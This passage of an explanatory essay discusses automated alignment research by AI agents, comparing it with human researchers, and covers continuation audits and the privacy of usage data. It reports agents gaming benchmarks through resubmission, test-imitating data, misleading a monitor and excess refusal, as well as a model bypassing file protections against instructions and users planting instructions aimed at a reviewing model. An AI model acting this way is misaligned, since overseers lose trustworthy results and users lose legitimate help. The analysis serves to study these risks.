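Agents worked on three to five benchmarks for each failure. The program combined the shares of the gap they closed using a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root, so agents had to make progress on every benchmark to score above zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%.

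For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a final benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests reduced almost all the failures in Petri's invented conversations and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The fixes made the models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The study's check on general ability missed these losses because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A developer would probably not accept such a loss in a product.

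### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose fixes. All had worked in AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. An appendix to the paper gives 82% for the agents' best method.

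Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. People submitted an idea and never learned how it performed, while the agents kept revising theirs and could choose the best of about 150 results. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's general abilities too much to count. People might have fixed some of these ideas if they had been able to try again.

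The difference in cost is easier to interpret. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the cost of the graphics processors. One human idea could cost $1,200, for eight hours of work at $150 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. These results support using agents to search through possible fixes, but people still chose the failures and benchmarks and set the rules.

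Some of the paper's test material came from people, including attacks that players wrote in an online game about prompt injection, but the paper does not describe using any developer's records of real conversations. The result therefore shows that agents can work quickly on good tests that already exist. Usage analysis matters most where no test exists, and Chen and colleagues recognise that agents then have nothing to work towards. They suggest building a tool to turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test.

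An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The revised title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures, which fits the evidence better.

In a further experiment, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 tested over 50 fixes on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 in about 60 hours. The best fix scored 65% on a combined Petri measure, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the agents had been trying to improve that same measure, so the score probably overstates how well the fix works.

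### How agents can improve a score without making a model safer

An agent that works towards one benchmark may solve only that benchmark. When Chen and colleagues gave agents one test of prompt injection, the best method closed 71% of the gap. On two other tests of the same failure, it closed 2% of the gap in one and widened the gap by 12% in the other.

Refusing more requests is another easy way to raise a safety score. In a week-long experiment on a larger open model, the researchers rejected the highest-scoring version because it refused too many harmless requests. It had scored more than twice as high as the best version they accepted. An agent that had only a classifier for harmful replies could make Priya's chatbot score as safer by having it refuse to discuss leases at all.

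Agents can also exploit luck. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents built training data that imitated the tests or tried to mislead the monitor. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but agents that hide it better might succeed.

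Luck inflates the best score even when no agent cheats. If 150 methods are equally good and each score has a random error of about 3 percentage points, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average. In the deception experiment, the top method did no better under Petri than one from the middle of the rankings. It isn't clear how much of this was due to luck and how much to the limits of the benchmarks.

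Real use protects well against some of these problems because it supplies new conversations every week, and an agent can't have trained on messages that nobody has written yet. An apparent improvement that came from luck or from memorising the old tests should mostly disappear on the new messages. But new conversations don't help if the judge stays the same and the agent has learned what the judge misses. The final check therefore needs a different judge and preferably some human labels.

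### Audits that begin with real coding sessions

Outside researchers have started to combine automated tests with records of real use. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 coding sessions from a public dataset, cut each one at a natural point, and had an AI auditor continue it by playing both the user and the computer's tools. The auditor steered each session towards a chance for the agent to overstep, such as a colleague's password in a nearby file when the agent's own had failed.

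The researchers tested three models in three situations, for a total of 900 audits. For a sample of 90, another model compared the audits with real sessions and tried to pick the real one. It chose the continued session 42% of the time. In the same comparison, it chose the original sessions 43% of the time and audits with entirely invented beginnings 29% of the time. Across all 900 audits, the model under test showed suspicion of an artificial setting in five and never said outright that it was a test.

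In the audits, Moonshot's Kimi K3 sometimes still bypassed file protections after an explicit instruction not to, while the other two models stopped completely. Developers can use such results to decide what to fix, but not to estimate how often the problem occurs in real use, because the auditor deliberately creates conditions that encourage it.

Lim and Neo report that Anthropic has started similar audits from selected internal coding sessions, and that another research project, LURE, adds a single request to the end of real sessions. Outsiders usually have to rely on public sessions. Lim and Neo took theirs from public software projects, which may be a poor guide to how agents handle a company's invoices or customer records. Public data could help independent researchers develop these methods, but it doesn't cover private business use.

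Automated audits can also give very different scores when the model under test hasn't changed. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave Petri's auditor extra material before it tested coding agents. In one pairing of auditor and model, access to a real software project lowered the average score for reward hacking from 4.8 to 1.3 on a scale of 1 to 10. In another pairing, records of the model's earlier tests raised the average from 1.7 to 6.1, and a short description of the earlier testing alone produced most of that increase. The extra material had no consistent effect on scores for sycophancy or compliance with harmful instructions.

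An automated researcher should therefore not be able to change the auditor's instructions or materials between attempts. Otherwise, it could report an improvement that came entirely from a weaker audit. The same problem complicates the use of real material, which may make an audit more realistic but also change how often the auditor provokes a failure.

### Letting agents learn from private conversations

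An agent diagnosing a failure would benefit from reading the conversations in which the failure occurred. But in the study by Chen and colleagues, agents wrote papers, shared code and created training data. If agents working from private chats did the same, their output could include a patient's illness or an employer's plans. Employees without permission to read the chats could then find private details in an agent's notes.

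The same study suggests a safer arrangement. Its agents never had access to the final test questions. They handed over a trained model, and a program under a separate account ran the tests and returned only the scores. A developer could protect conversations the same way, by having a separate program replay them through the new model and report only the failure rates.

Even a failure rate reveals a little about the conversations, and the privacy losses would add up over 150 scores. The developer would have to limit the number of checks or add more noise. A failure rate also wouldn't show the agent why its fix had failed. Invented examples based on broad patterns could help, as they did when Anthropic trained Claude on relationship advice.

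Users could also manipulate the results. Someone might write in a chat that any reviewer should label it harmless, and the model reviewing the chat might follow that instruction. Others might plant conversations to make a problem look more common than it is. A weekly check with a fixed question would be easier to predict than Anthropic's occasional studies, and users would have more reason to manipulate it if its results directly affected how the developer trained the next model.

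A rise in a common harm would be hard to fake. To raise a measured rate from 2% to 3%, an attacker would need to produce about 1% of all conversations. But doubling a rate of 0.01% would take only about 0.01% of conversations. On a service with five million conversations a day, that is about 500, which a group of automated accounts could produce. Before agents act on a sudden rise in a rare harm, authorised staff should check whether a few accounts are behind it.

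### Would faster feedback make models safer?

Usage analysis and automated research are worth connecting because each has what the other lacks. Agents can search through possible fixes cheaply and within hours, but they need to know which failures matter. Usage analysis can find failures that no benchmark covers, show where they are most common, and supply new conversations for testing. Anthropic's work on relationship advice went through most of these steps, with people connecting them. If agents could find a fix in two days, developers could repair many more of the problems they already know about.

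The case against is that faster research can produce mistakes faster than people can find them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could happen even if the AI agents doing the research were not trying to sabotage it. Much safety research depends on judgements that are hard to check, so people and agents may overlook the same errors. A developer could then become wrongly confident that a model was safe.

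Chen and colleagues answer that their own task is comparatively safe to automate, because fixed tests decide whether a method works. That argument is weaker for many of the failures that usage analysis finds. Someone with the lease can check whether Claude cited a clause that doesn't exist, but there is no clear answer to whether Claude should have challenged Tom's account of his sister. Even the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies often disagreed. On questions like this, agents would have to aim for high ratings from one model, and hundreds of attempts would give them many chances to exploit its mistakes.

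The case for automation is therefore strongest for narrow factual failures, such as calculator hacking, and weakest for emotional harm. Chen and colleagues also worry that safety research could fall behind work on making models more capable, where feedback is easier to get. For example, agents may improve a model's programming ability every hour while a study of a slow harm such as dependence is still in its first month.

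None of these studies tested the whole loop, but a developer could do so with fairly modest resources. It could pick a failure found with Clio, build a private test for it, and give agents two days to find a fix. It could then replay the following week's conversations through the old and new models. A judge the agents had never used would assess the responses, along with human reviewers for chats that users had agreed to share. If the failure became much rarer on the private test but not in the new conversations, the agents would have learned to pass the test without fixing the problem.
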